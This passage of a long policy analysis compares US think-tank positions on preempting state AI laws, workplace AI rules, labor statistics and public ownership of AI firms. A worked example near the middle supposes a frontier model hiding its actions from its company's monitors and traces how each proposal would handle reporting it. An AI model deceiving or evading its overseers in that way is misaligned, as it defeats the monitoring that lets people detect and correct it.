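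Fung also argued that Congress had to act quickly because no state had yet passed comprehensive AI regulation. But Colorado had passed an AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by software used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, with duties for both developers and the companies using the software. CAP's report counts it among the more comprehensive state laws, while Fung mentions Colorado only as a state with a privacy law. Fung does not define "comprehensive." The claim is defensible if the word means a law on AI in general or one already in force, because Colorado's law covered only high-stakes decisions and had not taken effect. The omission weakens the larger point only a little, since with one early state law in 2025, Congress would still have been better placed than it was on privacy in 2022, when five states had laws.

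More seriously, Fung supports "a temporary pause on state AI regulation" in the brief without saying whether it would stop states from enforcing existing laws, as the House moratorium would have. If PPI meant the same, people in 26 states would have lost protections for three years with nothing in their place. If PPI meant to block only new laws, the inconsistent rules Fung complains about would have stayed in force, but states couldn't have added more.

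Fung expected the expiry date to give Congress "time and a strong incentive" to write a federal law. It might, but companies that preferred no rules would also have an incentive to lobby for a longer pause, and states would already be unable to act.

### CAP's case against one

Nicole Alvarez's November 2025 report for the Center for American Progress (CAP) uses the failed moratorium as a case study in how such a measure can go wrong. Senator Ted Cruz's Senate version lacked the House version's exemption for criminal laws, although Utah, for instance, had just extended its law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. When the Senate's parliamentarian questioned whether the ban belonged in a budget bill, Cruz tied it to federal broadband money. The condition was supposed to apply only to a new $500 million, but CAP thought it probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at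 risk. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, but Blackburn turned against the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Alvarez warns that the vote does not mean 99 senators favour state AI laws, and thinks the measure failed because of how its sponsors drafted it to fit the budget rules. The warning proved sound, as Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, though Congress dropped that attempt too.

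Several of Alvarez's objections are about how the moratorium was drafted. It would have blocked state laws that "regulate" AI but allowed those that "facilitate" it. A law that paid for AI tutors in schools and required parents to consent before a child used one would do both. The definition of an AI system was broad enough to cover almost any software, and private companies could have sued states under the moratorium. Alvarez expects that leaving enforcement to the federal government alone would also go badly, because states would hesitate to pass anything without asking federal officials first, and a new administration could change the answer.

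Better drafting could fix much of this, and a three-year pause like the one PPI wants could exempt criminal law. Alvarez's other main objection is harder for PPI to meet. When Congress overrides state laws, it normally replaces them with a federal rule, but the moratorium offered no federal protection in return. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) also saw confusion on this point in much of the debate. Alvarez considers even five years dangerous without basic federal safeguards. Fung's shorter pause would reduce the time people go unprotected, but it does not guarantee them any federal protection when it ends.

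The report also says that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. This argument is persuasive for rules on a state's own institutions. One Texas court, for example, requires a certificate that lawyers have not used AI to fabricate evidence or citations, and it is hard to see why Congress should be able to forbid that. The argument is less persuasive for rules on AI companies, which Congress can regulate because they sell across state lines. Even there, a moratorium with no accompanying federal rule may be vulnerable, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 sports betting case, that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate and that a valid override has to regulate private parties. Supporters could answer that a moratorium gives AI companies a federal right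 to be free of state rules, like the one Congress gave airlines.

Alvarez then notes that large AI companies and their trade groups had requested an override in submissions to the White House and lobbied for the moratorium. Some smaller firms complained about the cost of complying with many state laws, and Alvarez concedes that their worries "may not be baseless". But the largest companies can afford to comply, so Alvarez suspects them of protecting their dominance. That might be true, but Congress can't judge whether uniform rules are a good idea from a company's motive for wanting them.

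CAP instead proposes minimum federal standards that states can exceed. Alvarez's model is the Clean Air Act, which set national standards but let California adopt stricter ones for vehicle emissions. More than a dozen other states then adopted California's rules. CAP doesn't reject every override of state law, and cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access, as a narrow and clear one. It wants the federal standards to start with a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, and also wants a national privacy law.

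### Two lessons from the same privacy bills

Fung and Alvarez both rely on two privacy bills that Congress failed to pass, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. Fung blames the states for the failures. Once a state has its own privacy law, its members of Congress defend it, so each new law adds defenders. Eighteen states had such laws by May 2024, and that year's bill never left committee. Fung concludes that Congress should block state AI laws before states pass them.

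Alvarez blames the companies for the lack of uniform rules, because they opposed the bills that would have created them. When Congress failed to act, people were protected only where states had acted, so Alvarez concludes that states should be allowed to act. Alvarez also thinks conflict between states gets Congress to act. In the 1990s, courts disagreed about when an online service was liable for what its users posted, and Congress responded with Section 230, which now shields platforms from liability.

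Fung describes the 2022 bill as a ceiling, while Alvarez describes it as a careful override that replaced some state privacy laws but kept others that protected consumers and civil rights. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a ceiling can have exceptions.

The 2022 bill fits Fung's theory poorly. Only five states had comprehensive laws at the time, and the objections Fung cites came from two Californians, Nancy Pelosi and Newsom. Opposition from the Speaker of the House and one large state with a strong law was enough to stop it. A pause on state AI laws in 2025 would not have removed California's influence in Congress or its officials' fear of a weaker national rule.

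Later events partly support both Alvarez and Fung. Bullock found that parts of the June 2026 draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53, so a state experiment did provide text for a federal bill, as Alvarez hoped. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states then signed a letter against the draft's override of state laws, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, and the sponsors narrowed the override. Fung had predicted this resistance. It came from both parties and from many states with no frontier law of their own, so loyalty to a particular statute can't explain all of it.

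### Third Way's sequence

Like PPI, Third Way wants to end the patchwork of state laws on AI developers, and like CAP, it thinks Congress must not leave a regulatory gap in doing so. In November 2025 Whittaker called for ending the patchwork, but only as part of a federal safety framework. Third Way's *Statement on Trump's Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws* was firmer about the sequence, saying that Congress had to set standards for AI development and "only then" could it deal with the patchwork. Whittaker also made a point that PPI and CAP don't stress, that if the United States removed its state rules and adopted no national ones, foreign regulators would in effect write the rules for American companies.

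In May 2026 Sexton added that states should align their requirements until Congress acts, and that Congress should then build on what they have agreed and "lock in" a single national standard. The national standard would be a ceiling in Fung's terms, but it would cover how companies build models and not how people use them.

Sexton does not say who would coordinate the states or which state's rule should win where they differ. The three laws already share a compute threshold, a requirement for a published safety plan and much of their wording. To remove the remaining differences, such as the reporting deadlines and Illinois's audits, a state would have to weaken its law or others would have to strengthen theirs. Some coordination happens without Third Way's help. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a task force of state legislators led by Doug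 Fiefia, a Utah Republican, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. Fiefia says they are working together because of concern about a patchwork of state laws.

The plan also depends on a clear line between building a model and using it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but it exempted general laws and rules on what happens after release. The Future of Privacy Forum considered this far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but expected the line to be hard to draw for laws that require changes to a model's training.

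Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than how lawmakers describe it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state law that requires companies to keep chatbots safe for children could count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's replacement for its 2024 Act. Trahan's office had listed fewer laws, including a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

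Whittaker's phrase, "state laws regulating AI developers", could be read just as broadly. Bullock's proposed solution would suit Third Way because Congress would override only the state rules that its own bill replaces, such as those on transparency, audits and incident reports. Third Way has not endorsed that or any other wording.

### Roosevelt and the coalition letters

Searches found no Roosevelt Institute statement on overriding state AI laws. Roosevelt also did not sign the main coalition letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which went to congressional leaders in June 2026. More than 100 organizations signed it, including the AI Now Institute and several large unions. They argue that the only way to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon is to train it not to, so almost any safety rule can be recast as a rule on development. They add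 that the threat of a long lawsuit alone would deter a state attorney general with a small budget.

CAP, Third Way and PPI are also missing from the list. CAP's absence is the best reason not to infer anything from Roosevelt's, because the letter asks for exactly what CAP wanted in November, a strong federal floor that states can build on. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the FRONTIER Act that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published in July, also quotes none of the four.

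### From the December order to a federal floor

In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also told other agencies to look for grants they could withhold, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They report that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, promised to leave child-safety laws alone, and that Democrats objected, as did Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida.

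The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which wanted the agencies to do more, complained in June that the Commerce Department had still not published its list, a delay that also held up the communications regulator. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, in reply, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the commission has no power to override state law.

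The administration had more effect on individual states. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Colorado had already postponed the original law in August 2025, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed after the letter. New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier laws after the order.

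The White House's March 2026 framework for a federal law would have stopped states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would have kept general laws against fraud, protections for children, and control over zoning and their own purchases. Third Way's *Statement on the White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called the framework "heavy on rhetoric" because it contained no enforceable standards. The statement did not comment on the override itself.

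The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is much narrower than the June draft. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchasing. Policy Gradients, whose publisher favours the bill, interprets the clause as covering only new state rules. On that reading, SB 53 would survive, but California could not add to it.

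Trahan's revision of 19 November would turn that clause into a floor. Democrats will control the House when lawmakers reintroduce the bill in January, so a floor now has a better chance there than a ceiling. Supporters still have to explain who decides whether a state law is more protective. A floor could also leave companies with rules that vary by state, and Keith reports that Schruers wants one national standard. At the same debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, few states would need to go further, and courts could handle direct conflicts case by case.

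CAP has the most reason to be pleased, because Trahan's revision is close to what it asked for a year earlier. The June draft met some of Alvarez's conditions by pairing the override with enforceable federal duties, but it still would have barred states from setting stricter rules. CAP does not appear to have commented on how either version treats state law.

PPI's case has weakened because Fung's best argument was that Congress could act before the states did, and three states have since enacted frontier laws. The June draft was the nearest Congress came to Fung's proposal, with the same three-year term and a federal rule in place from the start. It would not have affected most of the laws Fung complained about, because they govern how AI is used. PPI does not seem to have published anything on overriding state law since, so it is unclear whether it would now accept a federal minimum that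 states can exceed, ask for a federal standard that they cannot exceed, or still want a pause.

Third Way faces the most immediate choice. In August, Sexton wrote about both House proposals but did not discuss their override clauses. A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would provide the federal safety framework Third Way wants first but not the single standard it wants afterwards.

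### One reporting duty under four approaches

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue finds on 1 March 2027 that a frontier model its staff use has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors. The deception has hurt nobody but materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, so SB 53 requires the company to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March.

If PPI's pause had begun in January 2027, its effect on the company would depend on whether it stopped new state laws or the enforcement of existing ones, which Fung left open. If it stopped only new laws, SB 53 would still apply and the company would report as before. If it stopped enforcement, California could not punish the company for failing to report, and no federal agency would be entitled to a report either, until Congress passed a law or the pause ended in January 2030.

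Under CAP's floor, states could go beyond the federal minimum, so the company would report to California no matter what Congress required. Suppose the federal rule copied the June draft, which gives developers 15 days to report incidents to CAISI but leaves deception off its list. California's wider definition would still apply. For incidents that both laws cover, California could use SB 53's deference clause to accept the federal report, so the company would not have to file twice.

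Trahan's version of a floor could cause a dispute. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline and still left deception out of its definition, California would have the slower deadline but the wider definition. A court comparing the two laws as a whole might find either one more protective. Comparing them provision by provision would let California keep its definition but not its deadline. That seems more sensible, but the bill would need to specify it.

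Under Third Way's plan, California, New York and Illinois would first agree on one reporting deadline. If they chose 72 hours, the company would have until 4 March. Congress would later replace the three states' reporting duties with one federal duty, and the company would have to report this incident only if Congress kept deception in the definition. States could not add it back, so a mistake in the federal text would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it.

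The June draft would have suspended SB 53's reporting duty for three years and immediately replaced it with a federal one. The company might then have had no duty to tell anyone about the deception, unless the incident fitted another part of the federal definition. The draft did better on near misses, such as the theft of a model that had not yet been used to harm anyone. The company would have had to report the theft to CAISI, whereas SB 53 requires no report until harm occurs. After three years, California could have enforced its own rule again unless Congress renewed the override.

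## Rules on how AI is used at work and on consumers

Rules on use, which make up most state AI law, place legal duties on the employer, seller or public agency that runs a system. Legislators can write these rules without setting a compute threshold, and the agencies that already police wages, discrimination and fraud can often enforce them. Violations are hard to detect because a tenant or job applicant rarely knows that software turned them down, let alone why.

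### Bargaining over AI

The Roosevelt Institute would give workers a say over AI software before their employers use it on them. Elizabeth Wilkins made the general case in a September 2025 essay for the Aspen Institute, and Roosevelt Forward summarized the essay in *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* (2025). A few companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI already make the main decisions about AI by themselves, and Wilkins expects those decisions to favour shareholders and executives. The essay proposes requiring large AI companies to have federal charters that put workers on their boards and oblige directors to consider AI's effects on workers and communities, as well as profits. Wilkins also proposes that workers bargain with whole industries.

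This second remedy, sectoral bargaining, departs from usual American practice. A US union normally has to win the support of workers at one employer, often at a single site, and its contract covers only them. Under sectoral bargaining, worker and employer representatives set terms that every company in an industry must follow. A company that agreed to limit AI-related layoffs would then not lose business to a rival without such limits. California has a small-scale version in its Fast Food Council, which includes workers and employers and can raise the minimum wage at large chains.

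Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) cites an earlier Brookings analysis of more than 1,000 occupations, which found that the jobs most exposed to AI were the least unionized. The paper puts union membership at just under 6 percent of private-sector workers.

Hollywood's screenwriters are the best-known exception. The Roosevelt Institute's March 2026 blog post *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* describes the contract they won in 2023 after a five-month strike. It lets writers decide whether to use AI in their own work and bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or using it to get around minimum pay, but it doesn't ban AI. Ramamurti points out in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that other workers might want something different. Some might prefer a four-day week to more money, and others might welcome AI without extra pay because it takes over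 tedious tasks. This is a good argument for bargaining rather than a uniform rule, since Congress can't know what paralegals and bank clerks would each choose.

The screenwriters' success is less useful as a guide to how other workers could win similar terms. The writers' union already negotiated with the major studios as a group and could stop production by striking. Most office workers have neither advantage. The PRO Act, the labor bill most Democrats support, would make unions easier to form but would mostly leave them bargaining with one employer at a time.

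The March post also describes what unions have tried without new laws. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses, over 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union then demanded that hospitals keep unproven AI out of clinical settings. The National Domestic Workers Alliance built its own AI tool, which explains workers' rights and coaches them for negotiations. According to the post, states considered more than 350 bills on workplace technology in 2025, and blocking state AI laws would close off one of the few routes to concrete protections. Roosevelt has published this objection to preemption only in a blog post, and it concerns workplace laws, not frontier laws.

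### Caseworkers and gig nurses

Two Roosevelt Institute studies examine workplaces where employers or agencies introduced software with little input from workers. The first, *AI and Government Workers* (July 2025) by University of Pittsburgh researcher Samantha Shorey, covers state and local employees who handle permits, court records and benefit claims. Shorey drew on local news reports, scholarship, government documents and closed meetings with officials and technology companies. She did not conduct a new survey or test any system.

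In one of the study's examples, journalists asked New York City's chatbot whether a boss could take some of workers' tips, and it answered yes, though that is illegal. In a more serious one, Idaho and Arkansas used algorithms to set home-care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, and the algorithms drastically cut those hours without explanation. Idaho at first refused to show how its software worked, calling it a trade secret, and courts later ruled both programs illegal. The study also describes a useful chatbot, built by a Los Angeles nonprofit, that helps case managers search a 417-page benefits handbook and links to the original text so they can check its answers.

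Shorey questions whether human reviewers are the safeguard that officials often present them as. Nevada was building a tool to draft decisions on a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals, with state employees approving or overriding each draft. Research Shorey cites found that people tend to defer to an algorithm's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. Reviewers also lose the conversations with claimants that used to help them notice when something was wrong. A law that only requires a human to sign off could therefore leave the decisions to the software in practice.

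Shorey offers existing rules as models rather than drafting a law. New York's LOADinG Act, as Shorey describes it, bars state agencies from introducing new automated decision systems in public assistance. A 2025 order by Pennsylvania's governor, announced with the union for the state's benefits workers, commits the state to using employees' expertise when it evaluates AI. San José requires vendors to supply performance figures. The study's weakness is that it doesn't measure how often human caseworkers make the same mistakes. Better models would also make some of the errors rarer, though they could still leave a claimant with no explanation.

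For the second study, *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Ustek Spilda (2024) interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who find shifts through four apps: CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed. The software screens applicants, offers shifts and scores workers. Two nurses can get different pay for the same hour in the same hospital. On ShiftKey, workers bid against each other by naming the lowest rate they will accept. If a hospital cancels a CareRev shift more than two hours ahead, the nurse gets nothing, but a nurse who cancels late gets a lower rating and fewer chances to work. One nursing assistant with COVID-19 went to work because she could not find a way to cancel without losing attendance points.

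The apps often pay more than ordinary jobs. The nurses in the study averaged $59 an hour, compared with $45.42 for employed nurses nationally, and the assistants averaged $22, compared with $18.33. But most of these workers have to cover their own payroll taxes, equipment and health insurance. Wells and Ustek Spilda report that one assistant's $23 an hour fell to roughly $13 after costs. The fees they list, $6 a shift plus $2 for immediate payment, come to only about $1 an hour on an eight-hour shift, and they do not itemize the other costs.

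Thirteen of the 29 people interviewed said they had taken excessive risks with their own health or safety. Yet 19 planned to keep using the apps, mainly because they could choose their hours, which many needed to do to look after children or relatives. So few interviews can show how the apps work but not how common each problem is. The paper also describes gig nursing as a symptom of understaffed, badly run workplaces, so some of the dangers would remain if the apps closed.

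The Roosevelt Institute brief treats employee status as a necessary first step. Three of the apps classify nurses as independent contractors, which puts them outside minimum wage, overtime and sick pay laws. ShiftMed treats its nurses as employees, but they still reported missing equipment and unsafe workloads, so Wells and Ustek Spilda also want regulators to step in and nurses to help decide when and where facilities use the technology. They leave the details to legislators. The companies have lobbied for contractor status, which Colorado gave such workers in 2022. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a new AI Now study that found the platforms were still seeking exemptions from minimum wage and benefit requirements.

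Writing for Roosevelt, Lipton (2025) described a more specific rule in *Keeping an Eye on Surveillance Pricing and Wage Legislation*. A bill by Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib would ban companies from setting wages or prices with "surveillance data", which includes behavioural, biometric, personal and genetic information. Under the bill, an app could not offer a nurse less because she had accepted low rates before. The bill might still allow open auctions, where nurses name their own rates, so it could miss the practice that the interviewed workers described as a race to the bottom.

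### The uses CAP would prohibit

The same data can be used to raise prices as well as lower wages. The Center for American Progress would begin federal AI law with a set of bans, and its November 2025 report named those on abusive surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and algorithmic pricing as some of the most urgent. It would place guardrails on other higher-risk uses.

"Algorithmic pricing" is too broad a term for a ban. In August testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hedges (2026) used it for every kind of pricing based on data and models. That includes dynamic pricing, which changes prices in real time, as airlines do, so a ban on algorithmic pricing in this sense would outlaw ordinary airfares. Surveillance pricing adds the use of extensive data on shoppers' behaviour, collected without their awareness or informed consent. Algorithmic price fixing lets competing sellers coordinate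 prices through software. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted 33 state bills against price fixing of this kind by July 2025, up from seven the year before, and 26 of the 33 concerned rents. CAP presumably means surveillance pricing, since its example is a group of state bills on that practice.

Legislators would still have to choose how strict to be. Lipton reported that a California bill would ban prices based on personal data gathered through electronic surveillance, but would exempt insurance, discounts with published criteria and differences in the cost of serving a customer. New York chose to require only disclosure. Disclosure helps shoppers who can go elsewhere, but does little for those with only one pharmacy or airline nearby. The Federal Trade Commission found that companies were using data as detailed as mouse movements to set prices, but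 its Trump-appointed chair, Andrew Ferguson, later shelved the inquiry.

CAP's report does not define algorithmic discrimination either. The hard case is software that rejects more applicants from one group, perhaps because it relies on postcodes, even though nobody designed it to discriminate. A ban limited to intentional discrimination would not cover such software, while a ban on every unequal result could make many ordinary credit or hiring tests illegal.

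CAP's other proposal, a federal privacy law, would apply earlier, when data is collected. A shop couldn't base prices on browsing records that nobody was allowed to collect. CAP also argues that AI systems are only as safe and fair as the data behind them. The privacy law would help less against discrimination, because a landlord legitimately needs an applicant's income and address, and software can misuse both.

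CAP's fullest list of workplace proposals is in the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, a joint project with CAP, the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the National Employment Law Project. Employers would have to disclose their use of monitoring and automated decision systems. Congress would ban facial and emotion recognition at work, the monitoring of union activity, and the use of software to fire or discipline workers without human involvement. Workers would also get a warning and a chance to correct bad data before losing their jobs. Shorey's evidence suggests that the chance to correct data would protect workers more than human involvement would, because a hurried manager may approve whatever the software recommends.

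The joint agenda overlaps heavily with Roosevelt's, and includes the PRO Act and possibly sectoral bargaining. It departs from the usual case for a safety net by arguing that stronger unemployment insurance and low unemployment would let workers quit a workplace that uses AI to mistreat them, as well as help people who lose their jobs to AI. The agenda mentions guaranteeing jobs, which Shahi and Conner proposed for CAP in 2023, but only as something to consider. CAP has not estimated what any of this would cost or how many workers it expects to be displaced.

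### People who misuse the tool

Third Way starts from Sexton's principle that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than restrict the tool itself. The Take It Down Act of 2025 does this for intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI.

The principle suits this crime because each image has a victim and a publisher who acted knowingly. Even here, Congress went beyond punishment and required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, even if they neither made nor posted it.

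Third Way's principle is harder to apply to biased hiring software, since the employer may not know about the bias and the vendor may not have intended it. If "misuse" includes careless use, the principle would hold the employer responsible for the result, which is close to what CAP wants. If it covers only deliberate wrongdoing, nobody would be held responsible. Sexton's 2025 proposal for a "right to contest AI" in areas such as lending is a partial solution, but it depends on people learning that a decision about them was automated and having time to contest it.

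Third Way treats job loss separately from AI misuse, through retraining and its May 2026 roadmap, because an employer who lawfully replaces staff with AI has not misused it. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) found that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program more than 60 years old for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, failed to reach many of those it was meant for. A similar program for workers displaced by AI could do worse, since it is harder to prove that software cost someone a job than that a factory moved abroad.

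### PPI's case for measuring first

PPI wants better evidence on job loss before policymakers settle on a response. Beck Holtzman's September 2026 article for the Progressive Policy Institute sets several studies against each other:

| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
| European Investment Bank | Firms that adopted AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs at those firms |
| Yale Budget Lab | No major disruption of the labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release |
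| Stanford | A 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2025 |
| University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI | About 19 percent of US workers are in jobs where AI could affect at least half of the tasks |

All four findings could be true if AI's first effect is to reduce entry-level hiring. The 19 percent figure describes what AI could affect, and workers whose tasks change may keep their jobs. The Yale finding covers the whole labor market, so a sharp drop among people in their early twenties might not show up in the total. The firms in the European Investment Bank study could also have kept their existing staff while hiring fewer beginners.

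Holtzman's remedy is an extra $60 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose surveys most of this research uses. The agency's budget fell 13.8 percent after inflation between 2016 and 2025, and in January 2025 it nearly had to shrink the sample for the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The money would pay for an online questionnaire, which would raise response rates, and for running the old and new versions of the survey side by side until the BLS knows that they agree.

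However, President Trump asked Congress to cut the BLS by $56 million in 2026, to $648 million. Adding $60 million would bring the agency back to about its 2025 budget, so Congress would have to reject the cut and also fund the new surveys. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* also recommends faster data on AI adoption, but it recommends that the government explore a program for displaced workers at the same time, which it could expand if the numbers got worse. That approach seems better, because a program designed only after the data are clear would arrive after many people had lost their jobs.

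The newest evidence gives some support to both PPI and Roosevelt. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026, but claims did rise among college-educated workers exposed to AI. Claims are an imperfect measure. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that they have not risen with unemployment in 2026. They also miss most graduates who never found a first job, because people generally need a work history to claim, and the Stanford study found the damage in a similar group. Brookings reports that 55 percent of business leaders and 68 percent of investors surveyed this year expect less entry-level hiring, though it also finds no consensus on AI's effects so far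 and notes suspicions that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

PPI's premise that the overall effect on jobs is unsettled therefore still holds. Roosevelt's argument depends little on that effect, because the nurses' complaints are about pay, schedules and safety in jobs that still exist. Better labor statistics could one day show how many jobs AI has eliminated, but Congress doesn't need that number to decide whether an app may set a nurse's wage based on her past bids.

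PPI also wants AI to spread faster. Max Levin's paper on robots describes a bricklaying machine that does the work of about five bricklayers with one worker supervising. Levin expects such machines to move workers into safer supervisory jobs and ease a shortage of skilled labor, which may well happen while the shortage lasts. Roosevelt would want the other four bricklayers to have a say in what happens to them. The only restriction Levin proposes, safety standards for job sites, is a rule on use.

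### A dangerous model and a displaced worker

Rules on use would not have applied to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because no employer, seller or agency was using the model on anyone. Punishing misuse may deter someone from posting a fake nude, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign government's hackers, and prosecuting people after a deadly attack cannot save those it killed.

Such rules can still limit the damage a faulty model does once people rely on it. A hospital that followed the nurses' union and kept unproven AI out of clinical care would suffer little harm if a model turned out to be unreliable or easy to hijack. Wilkins's board seats could go further by letting worker directors at an AI company oppose a risky release. But staff at AI companies often own shares and might want the release as much as investors do.

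Rules on models do just as little for someone whose job disappears. The FRONTIER Act's test for catastrophic risk covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a model that safely replaced every insurance clerk in the country would not count as a catastrophic risk. Auditors, who weigh a model's benefits against its risks, might count cheaper insurance as a benefit. Third Way's pre-release review would at most delay the clerks' job losses by a few weeks while officials tested the model.

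| Rule | Wanted by | Effect on a dangerous model | Effect on a displaced worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide bargaining over AI | Roosevelt, CAP | Can limit where employers use it | Could win notice, retraining or limits on layoffs |
| Worker seats on AI company boards | Roosevelt | Directors could oppose a release | Indirect at best |
| Ban on firing by software alone | CAP | None | Covers dismissals that software decides, but not layoffs because software does the job |
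| Stronger unemployment insurance | CAP | None | Income while looking for work |
| Punishing misuse | Third Way | Penalties after the harm | None |
| Better labor statistics | PPI | None | Shows Congress where jobs are disappearing |
| Review before release | Third Way | Can delay or block it | A short delay |

Some campaigners want both kinds of rule. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions and allied groups asked for protections against AI that endangers workers' rights or exposes workers to discrimination. The Future of Life Institute, best known for warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, signed the letter after it went to Congress.

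## Public investment, competition and ownership of AI

Besides regulating AI, a government can pay for research and power lines, tax or break up AI companies, or own shares in them. Roosevelt wants the public to own part of the industry, while PPI and Third Way mainly want the government to help AI spread. CAP's main 2026 proposal in this area is about who pays for the electricity AI uses.

### How the public would get its shares

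Wilkins and Tucker's essay in The Nation supports "some version" of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, to hold shares in AI companies. Wilkins and Tucker did not draft legislation for the Roosevelt Institute.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax that companies could pay only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The government would then own half of the company, and every existing shareholder's stake would fall by half. The government would also receive half of any shares the company issued later, so the founders could not dilute its stake.

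The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training became more efficient, so it could fall, whereas the FRONTIER Act's threshold could only rise. A large company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business.

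The Trump administration has acquired its stakes through negotiation. In 2025 it demanded 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel when it ended a Biden-era grant to the company. By June 2026 it held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of itself, according to Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that some industry sources expected AI companies to donate stakes of 1 to 5 percent under the Trump version.

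Wilkins and Tucker like that a government can buy shares as fast as companies make deals. By contrast, President Biden's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund took two years to commit its money, and Trump then killed the program. This speed is a better argument for Trump's method than for Sanders's, because Sanders's tax would need an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), companies or their shareholders may also challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

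### What the shares would earn

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, proposes paying out 5 percent of the fund's value each year. At $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

Wilkins and Tucker expect much less. A fund that keeps its shares earns only dividends, which they estimate at tens of billions of dollars a year. Dividends of $50 billion would come to about $150 a person. The bill says payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. To pay out more than the dividends, the fund would have to sell shares voluntarily and lose votes, or Congress would have to find the rest of the money elsewhere. Some companies might pay no dividends. Fortune reported that OpenAI's internal documents project total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

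The shares could also collapse in value, as Wilkins and Tucker acknowledge. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the loss. That is true at first, because the public would have paid nothing for the shares. But once people relied on a yearly payment, the government would have a reason to protect AI share prices. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts but doesn't rule out other kinds of help.

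The left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research also criticizes proposals for an AI wealth fund, arguing that promoting one inflates a stock market bubble because investors may expect public money to flow into AI shares. This objection is strong against a fund that buys shares but weak against Sanders's version, which would dilute existing shareholders and probably push prices down.

### Who would vote the shares

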